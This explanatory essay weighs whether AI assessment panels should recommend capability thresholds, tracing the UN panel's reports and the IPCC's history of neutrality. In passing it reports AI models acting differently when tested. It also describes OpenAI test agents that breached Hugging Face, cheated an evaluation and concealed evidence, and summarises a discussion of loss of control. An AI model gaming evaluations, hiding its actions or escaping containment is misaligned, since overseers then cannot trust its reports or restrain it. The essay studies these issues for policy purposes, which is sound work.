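# Scientific assessment panels on AI: should they recommend capability thresholds or only inform them?

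## What assessment panels do and what a capability threshold is

An assessment panel is a group of experts with a mandate from governments to review existing research and report what researchers know, what they dispute and what nobody knows yet. Two such panels now cover artificial intelligence (AI), and both aim to inform policy without prescribing it. That aim is hard to interpret when the subject is dangerous abilities. A panel could write that the best AI models now give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. It could also write that no company should release a model with that ability unless certain safeguards are in place. The first statement describes a level of ability, while the second makes that level a capability threshold and attaches a duty to it. It is an open question whether panels should recommend such thresholds or only describe abilities and leave governments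 to set the thresholds.

AI companies already set capability thresholds for their own models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) pointed out in its *Preliminary Report* that they do so without standardised evaluation or outside verification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no established mechanism for checking, before a release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. If a panel declines to name a threshold, the companies' thresholds therefore remain in place, at least until a government sets its own.

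### The two AI panels and their climate predecessor

The older of the two AI bodies shares its name with the report it produces, the International AI Safety Report. It dates from the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the second edition, which came out in February 2026. The writers decide the content themselves and make no specific policy recommendations.

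The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members were chosen from over 2,600 applicants, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. They elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, so Bengio now helps lead both bodies. The panel released its preliminary report on July 1, 2026, and the United Nations (2026) announced that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027.

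Both take their rule against prescription from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988 to assess published climate research. The IPCC describes the rule as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", meaning that authors report evidence that bears on a decision but do not tell governments what to decide. Governments play a much larger role in the IPCC than in either AI body. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that a plenary of all member states decides the IPCC's rules of procedure, whereas the resolution behind the UN's AI panel left such rules vague. Government delegates also approve each IPCC report's summary for policymakers line by line in session with the authors.

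### Regulators, standards bodies and testing institutes

Regulators, standards bodies and testing institutes do work that sounds similar to an assessment panel's. A regulator makes or applies binding rules and penalises those who break them. The United Nations says its panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". A standards body writes technical specifications, which companies adopt by choice or because a law refers to them. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, for example, run a joint committee on AI. Staff at a testing institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, examine models directly, measuring what they can do and looking for ways around their safeguards.

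Members of an assessment panel mostly read and synthesise what academics, institutes and companies have published, so they depend on other people's access to AI systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledged that the companies under evaluation design most of the methods for evaluating safety, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. A panel that wanted to set a capability threshold would, for now, have to rely largely on the companies' own measurements.

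The European Union has a similarly named body, the scientific panel of independent experts, which supports enforcement of the EU AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), it advises the EU's AI Office on evaluation methods and the classification of models, and has the power to alert the office to systemic risks. Neither of the two international panels has a regulator to advise.

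### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a stated response begins, such as stronger safeguards or a halt. The best-known examples are in frontier AI safety frameworks, documents in which developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models set out how they plan to identify and handle severe risks. Most of these plans rely on "if-then commitments". For example, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy a biological weapon, the developer adds security measures and monitors use in real time.

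OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that Bengio and colleagues tabulated in February 2026, has two capability thresholds. A model is "High" in cybersecurity, for example, if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards and security controls in place. It is "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must then halt further development until its safeguards and controls meet a stricter standard. Each threshold combines a capability level with a required response, and people who argue about thresholds often have only one of the two in mind.

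Threshold levels can be much more exact than "unprecedented new pathways". Magic, a smaller developer, ties its thresholds to scores on capability benchmarks, which are standardised tests of what a model can do. xAI also uses public benchmarks. But a benchmark can no longer distinguish between models once most of them score near the top, and some models now behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

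Companies also change their thresholds, or restructure the documents that contain them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with required security and deployment standards for each. When it released a third version in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings from two years of use. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, the main text covers a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and the notes on AI Safety Levels are in an appendix. The first numbered section contains safety recommendations for the whole industry, so a company with a commercial stake in the answer is already giving the kind of advice that the two panels have ruled out for themselves.

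### Risk thresholds, risk tolerance and red lines

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, is a level of risk, stated as likelihood and severity of harm, above which someone judges an activity unacceptable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities as sources of risk and not as risks in themselves, since harm also depends on who uses the model, against what target, and how well the target is defended. The same model may therefore pose unequal risks in two countries if only one closely monitors sales of laboratory reagents. A single capability threshold for both countries would be too strict for one, too lax for the other, or both.

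Legislation comes closest to putting numbers on a risk threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could "plausibly contribute" to an event that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. This definition gives figures for severity but not for likelihood. Developers are vaguer still. Cohere grades the likelihood and severity of harm in context in four bands from low to very high, and Bengio and colleagues observe that frontier frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. The label "risk threshold" is also a poor guide, because Bengio and colleagues use it more broadly, for limits that combine capabilities with computing power, reach and other factors. The surest way to tell a capability threshold from a risk threshold is to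 check whether the test measures ability or expected harm.

Risk tolerance is how much risk a decision-maker will accept in return for the benefits of an activity. Meta's framework implies a tolerance somewhere between "moderate" and "high" risk, because Meta will release a model at moderate risk with appropriate security measures but will not release one at high risk. Most companies' frameworks reveal about as much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and no company reached 25% on defining its tolerance. The frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without tying them to measurable conditions. A company that doesn't state its tolerance still has one, implicit in the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can hardly examine it or notice when it loosens.

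Some companies state their tolerance in terms of marginal risk, meaning the risk a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is reasonable because withholding a model does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. But several developers measure risk against their competitors, and Stelling and colleagues worry that this could lower standards across developers, because each release would make the next one look harmless.

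A red line is a threshold that nobody may cross, whatever safeguards they offer. The idea comes from arms control, where governments prohibited chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines outright instead of managing their risks. Few developers have anything like it. OpenAI's "Critical" level is a capability threshold with a severe response rather than a red line, because work may resume once the safeguards are good enough. Meta's instruction to stop development at "critical" risk is closer to a red line, at least as Bengio and colleagues summarize it, with no condition attached. They also note the usual objections that red lines are hard to agree on and harder to enforce.

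Stelling and colleagues connect these concepts in an order taken from practice in other high-risk industries. The risk tolerance is set first, as a probability and a severity. Analysts then model how harm could come about and choose a key risk indicator, which is a measurable sign that the risk is rising, such as a score on a test of laboratory knowledge. They pair it with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own, and if it cannot, the developer pauses. The pairing is sound only if, according to the model of harm, the remaining risk stays within the tolerance.

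Suppose a government will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people. Analysts estimate that the risk exceeds that level once novices with a model's help can complete six of ten laboratory steps, unless filters stop nearly all requests for such help. The capability threshold is then six steps, and the filters are the response. A government that accepts only a one-in-ten-thousand chance might get a threshold of four steps from the same evidence. In practice, estimates of how ability translates into probability of harm are weak, and there is no agreed best method for making them. Jackson and colleagues complain that even "meaningful uplift", a standard phrase for the help a model gives a would-be weapon maker, is not defined with the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

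### Five things a panel can do

Between describing an ability and drawing a line there are intermediate steps, and a panel can stop at any of them. Applied to a single ability, help for novices who want to make a biological weapon, the steps might read as follows (the wordings and the levels A and B are invented):

| Step | What the panel does | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reports findings | "Novices with access to the model completed more laboratory steps than novices without it." |
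| 2 | Flags a concern | "This ability is growing faster than the safeguards against its misuse and needs governments' attention." |
| 3 | States what follows from each possible limit | "A government that accepts this much risk would need strict safeguards from level B; one that accepts a tenth as much would need them from level A, at a higher cost." |
| 4 | Proposes a range | "The limit should lie between levels A and B." |
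| 5 | Recommends one line | "No developer should release a model above level A without strict safeguards." |

Assessment panels normally report findings. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. This length is called a model's time horizon, and it is measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, at a stated success rate for the model. The finding is not enough to determine how long a time horizon is too long.

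Reporting still involves some judgement. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Anyone who summarises such tests has to decide how much evidence to require before writing that a model "can" give such help rather than that it "might". Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. Accepting or rejecting a claim always carries some risk of error, and when an error has consequences, the standard of proof is partly a moral choice.

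A panel that flags a concern tells governments to look at an issue but doesn't say what they should do about it. The EU's scientific panel can do this formally, through its alerts. The UN panel did it informally when it called AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, "a step change that demands action". Flagging suits what both AI panels call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on AI before the evidence is good and waiting until it may be too late to act. A flag does less harm than a rule if the concern is mistaken, though it probably also achieves less if the concern is right.

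Stating what follows from each possible limit is also called conditional pathway mapping. The panel takes several goals or tolerances as given and works out, for each, where the limit would fall and what measures, costs and side effects would come with it. The IPCC does this for limits on global warming. If the results are set out in a table with a row for each goal or tolerance, the panel does not choose among the rows, but somebody has to decide which ones to include. That decision affects how readers judge the options, since a risk of one in a hundred looks unacceptable when the most lenient row is one in a thousand.

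A panel that proposes a range from A to B may mean that, for one given tolerance, the evidence can't place the limit more exactly. The range is then an error bar and belongs with step 3. Or the panel may mean that any limit below A would be needlessly strict and any limit above B reckless. In that case it has supplied part of the tolerance itself and has started to recommend, even if it calls the result something else.

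Recommending a single threshold can still be modest or drastic, depending on what response it triggers. A panel might recommend the level at which outside testers must examine a model and leave any decision to halt to governments. Google's framework already has something like this lower threshold, in early-warning tests with their own alert thresholds. Conversely, a panel might define a level of ability only to make its reporting clear, and a legislature might later attach a ban to it. The panel's definition would then determine where the ban begins, even though the panel had made no recommendation.

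## What the two AI panels may say and what they have said

Neither AI panel has recommended a capability threshold in its main report, and their mandates only partly explain why. Both panels describe their work as non-prescriptive, but the UN panel's members have made a fair number of recommendations on other subjects, and no government has the power to remove those recommendations.

### The International AI Safety Report

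As chair, Bengio is ultimately responsible for the report that came out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Experts nominated by governments and international organisations advise the writers, who keep full discretion over the content. A nominee can object to a passage, but governments don't vote on it. The writers therefore apply the ban on specific policy recommendations to themselves.

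In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues described developers' capability thresholds and the idea of red lines without endorsing either. Their findings that numerical risk thresholds are missing and that release decisions go unchecked come close to advice. A reader can easily conclude that regulators should demand numbers and that somebody else should check the decisions, but the writers did not say so. On the five-step scale from reporting to recommending, they mostly stayed at step 1 and sometimes reached step 2, flagging a concern.

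### Resolution 79/325

The UN panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has a more formal mandate. According to its *Preliminary Report*, the General Assembly asked in resolution 79/325 for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel delivers them in an annual summary report, which must be policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive". It may add thematic briefs when it sees a need. Its members serve three-year terms in their personal capacity, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

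Being limited to existing research may restrict the panel as much as the word "non-prescriptive" does. Members have no mandate to run a laboratory trial to find the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous. If nobody has published such a trial, they can only report the gap. But the wording doesn't stop them from setting out what would follow from each of several possible thresholds, since that would analyze research without prescribing a threshold.

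There is also no one above the panel to decide what counts as prescriptive. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the bloc wanted governments to have a limited channel for giving the panel administrative guidance. The Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so the resolution is vague about procedure and provides for no plenary of member states. The two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must both write and administer the rules. Oweke adds that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, so the panel can publish its quickest and most topical judgements with the fewest checks.

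The resolution does set one firm boundary by confining the panel to "the non-military domain". The panel infers that chemical and biological misuse falls outside its remit where it concerns the military. Misuse by non-state actors remains within it, and the panel lists this as an evidence gap because, although studies show AI lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, the extent of the risk is poorly understood.

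This division complicates thresholds because the same ability could help both a lone novice and a state weapons programme, though the state probably needs the help less. If the panel estimated the harm from a given level of ability, it would have to leave out any harm from military use. A government that based a limit on that estimate would set the limit too high if military use accounted for much of the harm.

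### Findings and recommendations in the preliminary report

The panel wrote its preliminary report quickly. In the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript of the co-chairs' appearance before the General Assembly on June 19, Bengio described seven thematic working groups whose members circulated drafts and met every week. A smaller group of volunteers made urgent editorial decisions. Ressa later said the writing took about a month and a half. Bengio also said the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts, which it had not yet done. As one might expect from this process, the text is uneven, mixing cautious summaries of research with passages that could come from a think tank's list of proposals.

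The passage on thresholds is one of the cautious ones. The panel wrote that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed "internally defined risk thresholds". It cites the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it mostly means capability thresholds. Elsewhere it observes that without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. It doesn't propose that governments set their own thresholds, or name a capability level that should trigger any action.

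The panel came closest to a capability threshold in a box on "dangerous cybercapabilities". The box concerns Mythos, an Anthropic model that proved unusually good at finding flaws in software. One flaw it found, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent has to reproduce known vulnerabilities, preview models from 2026 succeeded 83.1% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the previous generation and 22.6% for systems a year earlier. The panel wrote that developers limited access to a select group of organisations because the stakes were so high.

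That is nearly a complete capability threshold. It includes a measured ability, a judgement that the ability is dangerous, and a response that some developers have already adopted. The panel left out only the score that should trigger the response and whether the response should be compulsory.

The panel was much more willing to take positions on other subjects. The table places some of these statements on the five-step scale, which was made for thresholds and so fits statements about other policies only loosely.

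| Statement in the preliminary report | Nearest step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers define their own thresholds, without external verification | 1, reports findings | It describes a practice and attaches no duty to it |
| Agentic AI is a step change that "demands action" | 2, flags a concern | The call to act is clear, but the sentence leaves the action open |
| Four ways of releasing a model differ in outsiders' control and in the developer's ability to limit misuse | 3, states what follows from each option | The panel compares the options and chooses none |
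| A UN-based platform is "one promising option" for dialogue between developers, states and scientists | 4, narrows the choice | It favours one host but leaves room for others |
| "Legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems | 5, recommends | It names a kind of policy and calls it necessary |
| The "most urgent governance shift required" is from content moderation to system architecture | 5, recommends | It sets a direction and ranks it above all others |

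In the last entry, content moderation means removing or labelling individual posts, pictures and videos. The panel wants governments to regulate the systems that produce and spread persuasive material, including how companies design them and whom they target. This may well be right, but it is still advice about what to regulate, and no experiment could establish what is "most urgent".

The panel does not make its boldest recommendations where its evidence is best. It has experimental results on persuasion, such as a finding that additional training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive. But in its list of evidence gaps, it acknowledges that the pathway from individual conversations with AI to effects on society, such as the erosion of people's shared sense of what is true, "remains poorly understood". It uses almost the same words about biological misuse, where it recommends nothing.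 So neither its mandate nor the state of the evidence fully explains why it avoids capability thresholds. A likelier reason is that a general call to regulate "system architecture" offends nobody in particular, whereas recommending a threshold at some CyberGym score would mean telling identifiable companies to withhold identifiable products. The working groups may also have interpreted the rule against prescription differently.

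The text even contains something like a red line. At the end of a paragraph on AI agents, the panel wrote that liability, oversight and incident-reporting rules need to ensure that societies "do not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Taken literally, this is stricter than any developer's framework, because it makes no exception for systems with safeguards or for harms that are very unlikely. On the panel's own account of the risks, it might rule out most of the leading models. The members presumably did not mean it that way. Forty people can agree to such a sentence because, unlike a capability threshold, it doesn't commit them to a view on which systems have that potential.

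### The co-chairs in their own names

When reporters ask for recommendations, Bengio and Ressa describe a stricter rule than the panel followed in its text, but they speak much more freely when giving their own views.

At the launch on July 1, according to the United Nations transcript, Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to analyse new models before their release. In June the US Department of Commerce had forced Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days, which Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) call a reckless use of executive discretion in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Bengio answered that the panel's role was not to make recommendations and that doing so would politicise its work. Ressa admitted that this "may sound like a cop-out", but said "the facts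 are there" in the box on Mythos.

A reporter from AFP then asked about climate change, where she thought scientists had described the problem for years without result before they began telling governments what to do. Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". People who had watched the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries had advised the panel to separate the two cleanly. Ressa, his co-chair, answered the same question by citing the "most urgent governance shift", which she called the "strongest directional claim in our report". In making that claim, the panel departed from the separation Bengio had just described.

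Bengio sometimes stops just short of a recommendation. When a reporter asked about countries that lack their own AI infrastructure, he said that no such country could manage the challenge alone and told the reporter to "jump to your own conclusions". When asked what would improve the evidence, he objected that this was a request for a recommendation, then said that independent research on AI's effects lacks public money. Both answers are worded as findings, but almost any listener could tell what policy he had in mind.

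The co-chairs' prepared statements go further still. In the release that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) issued with its report, Bengio addressed only the limits of knowledge, saying that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa said that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" are "too high". That is a judgement about risk tolerance, and the panel's report contains no such judgement about AI as a whole. In a joint message quoted in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, the two wrote that the race for competitive advantage is leading the world into risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated". The report describes the UN platform as "one promising option", but Ressa described it to UN News (2026) as the body set up to provide the multilateral solution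 that AI needs.

Members of an assessment panel may still express their own opinions, and Bengio argued at the launch that scientists ought to take part in policy debates outside the panel. But the public can't easily tell the two roles apart. Ressa once made the distinction explicit, telling reporters "This is me speaking not as a panel chair". But the panel's own press release quoted her "too high" remark under her title as co-chair.

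### Broad consensus and the panel's independence

The panel describes its report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. According to the disclaimer, agreement was broad "but not unilateral", presumably a slip for "unanimous". Ressa, however, told the General Assembly that consensus "has a cost" because 40 scientists who have to agree will build toward the centre, and the result is "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". At the launch she called it "the minimum we all agree on".

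These descriptions conflict. If members may reject individual points, the text can contain claims that some of them find too alarming, in which case it is not a floor. This matters for any future threshold, because the present wording could cover both a limit that all 40 members regard as the least that safety requires and one that 25 of them support, though the first would carry much more weight.

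One of the main complaints from Tucker and colleagues, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, is the lack of visible disagreement. The panel has a mandate to document scientific consensus and disagreement, but they say it presents a "smoothed" consensus. They are not hostile to the project, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed such a panel.

Their complaint is only partly fair. In its economic chapter, the panel presents rival forecasts of AI's contribution to growth that span an order of magnitude, and contrasts American data showing a fall in young workers' employment with Danish data showing almost no effect. The panel presents much less of the disagreement about the future of AI. Bengio told reporters at the launch that some researchers think progress has reached a plateau, though he sees no evidence of one, and that others expect the exponential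 trend to continue. He said the report "really hammers" this uncertainty. But the report's list of possible trajectories follows a single course, from today's agents to self-improving ones. It mentions shortages of energy and data but includes no scenario in which progress stalls. Anyone setting a capability threshold would want to know about this disagreement, because it concerns how soon models might reach that threshold.

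Tucker and colleagues also doubt that the panel has shown its independence from industry and from states. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it has published no declarations of its members' interests. The UN office that runs the panel's secretariat has its own policy mandate. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. Oweke had already noted that four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. A threshold would directly affect those companies' products, so undisclosed interests would do more damage to a recommended threshold than to a general survey of the science.

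Another objection, from Tucker and colleagues, is that the panel's claims about capabilities rely heavily on sources from developers or close to them, although the panel itself warns that developers assess their own models. Their example is the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It is not the best example, because that estimate comes from METR, a research organisation, rather than an AI developer. The panel's references include better ones. The panel cites two Anthropic publications for its statement that nobody outside the companies verifies developers' thresholds. Its box on Mythos relies on one of these publications and on an account by Mozilla, which used the model to find flaws in its Firefox browser.

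The panel also draws some of its evidence from the older of the two AI bodies, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the evidence dilemma, the point about developers' goodwill and the claim that current governance instruments are insufficient. Bengio leads one body and co-leads the other, so the two panels' agreement on these matters is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the panel puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and treats the harms of existing systems thinly. The panel gives whole chapters to human rights, languages, children and the information people rely on, and its one "most urgent" priority concerns the last of these. But Tucker and colleagues are right that the panel never explains how it ranked its topics. They want it to publish how it assesses evidence, how it handles minority positions and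 how much agreement counts as consensus. They also ask for calibrated language, with fixed terms for how confident the members are in each finding. If the panel adopted these practices, governments could at least see how firmly its members supported a proposed threshold.

### The first thematic brief

The panel published its first thematic brief on September 21, 2026, in an "advance unedited version," as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief was about an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had disclosed the breach in July, so the panel produced its assessment in about two months.

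The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, offers two readings of the incident. The "immediate lesson" is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. The graver concern is that developers' training methods may produce agents that form their own goals, disregard safety instructions they know about and hide what they are doing. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's argument for taking the second reading seriously. A system that errs because it lacks knowledge improves as it becomes more competent, but a capable system that pursues the wrong goal can behave worse. The panel wrote that the agents in this case pursued a goal nobody had given them, which was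 to cheat on an evaluation and conceal the evidence.

In one respect the panel was more careful here than in July. It separated what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents, and it neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as reassuring. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Bengio drew the same distinction at an event that day, saying that scientists know some things about AI risk and can only plausibly extrapolate others, on which experts still disagree. Joelle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, warned that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Yet the panel also concluded in its release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and panel member Qinghua Lu said in the release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new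 ones". The headline of dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* suggests that the news agency behind it took this as a recommendation.

The release names no capability threshold, but a legislator could base one on its definition of loss of control, which is when people can no longer count on being able to steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The release also gives a reason to doubt that a capability threshold would be enough by itself. Bengio explained that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three came together this summer. A limit on capability addresses only one of these conditions. Proper network isolation might have prevented the same agents from doing damage outside, and somewhat weaker agents might still have broken out of a badly secured network.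 The panel had made a related point in July, writing that evaluators must examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, and not just the model.

On the day the brief appeared, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. According to dpa-AFX, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the declaration's call to explore an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". His summary does not specify the thresholds or who would define them.

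## How the IPCC's rule against prescription arose and is enforced

In the 1980s, climate scientists had to decide whether to propose limits themselves. Some did, under the auspices of the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG), a six-member panel that preceded the IPCC. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), set it up in July 1986 with the International Council of Scientific Unions, and each sponsor nominated two experts.

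The sponsors gave the group no budget. Bert Bolin, a member who later became the IPCC's first chair, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle" (Agrawala 1997, *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*). Another member obtained a grant from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in the autumn of 1987, at Villach in Austria and Bellagio in Italy. The workshops led to a proposal that policymakers cap warming at 0.1 °C per decade and sea-level rise at 20 to 50 millimetres per decade. According to Oppenheimer and Petsonk's *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, the experts framed the target as a rate because forests and coastlines cope better with slow change than fast. After considering coral reefs and other impacts, they added a limit of one or two degrees on total warming.

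The Stockholm Environment Institute published these targets in *Targets and indicators of climatic change*, edited by Rijsberman and Swart (1990). The contributors agreed on them at a three-day workshop in Rotterdam and wrote the executive summary there. They acknowledged important scientific uncertainties but saw these as a reason to "periodically review and adjust targets", not to wait. Setting such targets is at least step 4 on the five-step scale from reporting to recommending. Climate diplomats used the two-degree figure for a long time afterwards.

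It's less clear on whose behalf the experts made their recommendations. Agrawala stresses that the 1987 limits did not come from the six appointed members, many of whom had little control over the workshops. A participant writing for the Environmental Defense Fund thought the AGGG's main accomplishment was perhaps to give "official auspices" to a more activist group of experts. The limits therefore had some official standing, although no government had asked for them.

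Agrawala also objects to the limits themselves. He doubts that anyone could justify one threshold for so many different natural and economic systems, even ten years later. He adds that describing warming below any such threshold as "tolerable" is a value judgement, which scientists were not qualified to make. Better research could not have answered this second objection, though it might have answered the first.

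### Why governments wanted their own panel

The WMO's Executive Council had asked for an "intergovernmental mechanism" by June 1987, a few months before the Villach and Bellagio workshops, so overstepping at those workshops cannot be why governments replaced the AGGG.

Agrawala traces the request to a disagreement inside the US government. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, had just helped bring about a convention on the ozone layer. He wanted another on climate and wrote to the US Secretary of State to urge action. The Department of Energy didn't accept the scientific case from the 1985 Villach conference because the conference report was "not prepared by government officials". The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and wanted to put off expensive measures. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency were open to a convention, but wanted governments to take part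 in an assessment first. An intergovernmental panel partly satisfied each of them. Skodvin adds in *Origin and Design* that the United States probably also wanted more control over any decision to limit emissions.

Other governments had their own reasons. The AGGG did not have to report even to its three sponsors' governing bodies, and one observer compared its members to private consultants to the sponsors' heads. Pearce and Mahony (2023) describe it as arguably too distant from the policy process to be effective. Bolin told a colleague that many developing countries did not trust assessments "in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated". Attendance from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, grew from 14 countries at the IPCC's first plenary in 1988 to 98 in 1995.

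Governments, then, disliked the AGGG mainly because it answered to nobody they controlled. This weakens the common argument that the AGGG's fate proves governments will discard a panel that recommends a specific number. An AI panel that recommended a threshold at governments' request would avoid that main objection, though Agrawala's point about value judgements would still apply.

### How the IPCC became neutral

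The IPCC's original role went beyond science. The UN General Assembly, in a resolution proposed by Malta, asked for "recommendations", including on elements of a possible climate convention. That work fell to the IPCC's Working Group III. A US State Department official chaired the group, and legal experts and negotiators predominated in it.

In the summary of its 1990 report, the IPCC said its purpose was not to "select or recommend political actions", although the information "might tend to suggest one or another option". It left the choice to governments and treaty negotiators. Many of the participants were also government officials, so the disclaimer partly protected their own freedom to negotiate later.

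Some large developing countries, particularly Brazil and Mexico, distrusted a process that rich countries dominated. They pressed for the General Assembly to take over the treaty talks, and in 1990 it created a separate negotiating committee. Governments signed the resulting UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. Mahony argues in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* that this split strengthened the IPCC's view of itself as a scientific body. Working Group III had once debated what to do about climate change, but its 1995 report was titled "Economic and Social Dimensions of Climate Change".

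The rule against prescription is therefore partly a division of labour. The IPCC could more easily stop discussing what a treaty should contain once another body had that job.

### The text of the rule and the slogan

The rule exists as a formal version and a less formal slogan, and people usually quote the slogan. The IPCC (2010) used it in a statement on its principles and procedures, and Mahony quotes a longer version from 2013, "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive".

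The formal rule is in paragraph 2 of the Principles Governing IPCC Work, which governments approved in 1998 and have amended several times. Under this rule, IPCC reports "should be neutral with respect to policy". Authors may still have to discuss, objectively, the science, technology and economics that bear on how a particular policy would be applied (IPCC, 1998).

The paragraph does not contain the word "prescriptive", and its "should" is milder than the slogan's "never". It also explicitly allows analysis of individual policies. IPCC authors can estimate how a carbon tax would affect emissions, prices and poor households, as long as they don't advise anyone to adopt it.

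Neutrality is a stricter standard than avoiding prescription. A newspaper that printed ten articles on one candidate's failings and none on the other's would not be neutral, even if it never told anyone how to vote. The UN's AI panel must produce "non-prescriptive" summaries, but it could concentrate on the dangers of one kind of model without breaking that rule. IPCC authors who did something similar could be accused of bias under paragraph 2.

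### Enforcing the rule from outline to approval

Governments control the beginning and end of an IPCC report, and experts do most of the work in between. At the start of a cycle, government representatives meet in plenary and set the agenda, which the working groups turn into detailed outlines. During this stage, known as scoping, governments can make value judgements that authors may not make themselves. For example, policymakers requested the IPCC's special report on 1.5 °C of warming, so the authors could describe the consequences of that limit at length without having chosen it.

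Governments and organisations next nominate experts, and the IPCC's elected officers select the writing teams from the nominees. The selection criteria include expertise, geography, gender and discipline (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). Drafting and review typically take a year and a half to two years. An AI panel could hardly copy this timetable for a capability threshold, because AI models' time horizons would double three to six times in two years at the rates that the UN's AI panel cites.

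Outside experts review the first draft, then governments and experts review a second. For Working Group II's part of the 1995 assessment, 700 experts from 58 countries took part in the first round, with 20 to 60 of them reading each chapter. Agrawala, who worked as an analyst for that working group, found that US industry lobbyists had submitted identical comments through several channels, which made a minority view look more popular than it was. Reviewers who agree with a passage also rarely write in to defend it.

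In 1995 a chapter on the social costs of climate change valued a human life at $1.5 million in OECD countries and $150,000 in developing countries. Using these figures to add up damages built a very contentious view of whose deaths matter into a technical estimate. The plenary refused to approve Working Group III's report that July. Authors had wide discretion over which comments to accept, and Agrawala blames a lack of outside supervision over how they handled critical ones. The IPCC has since added review editors to its procedures to check how authors handle comments.

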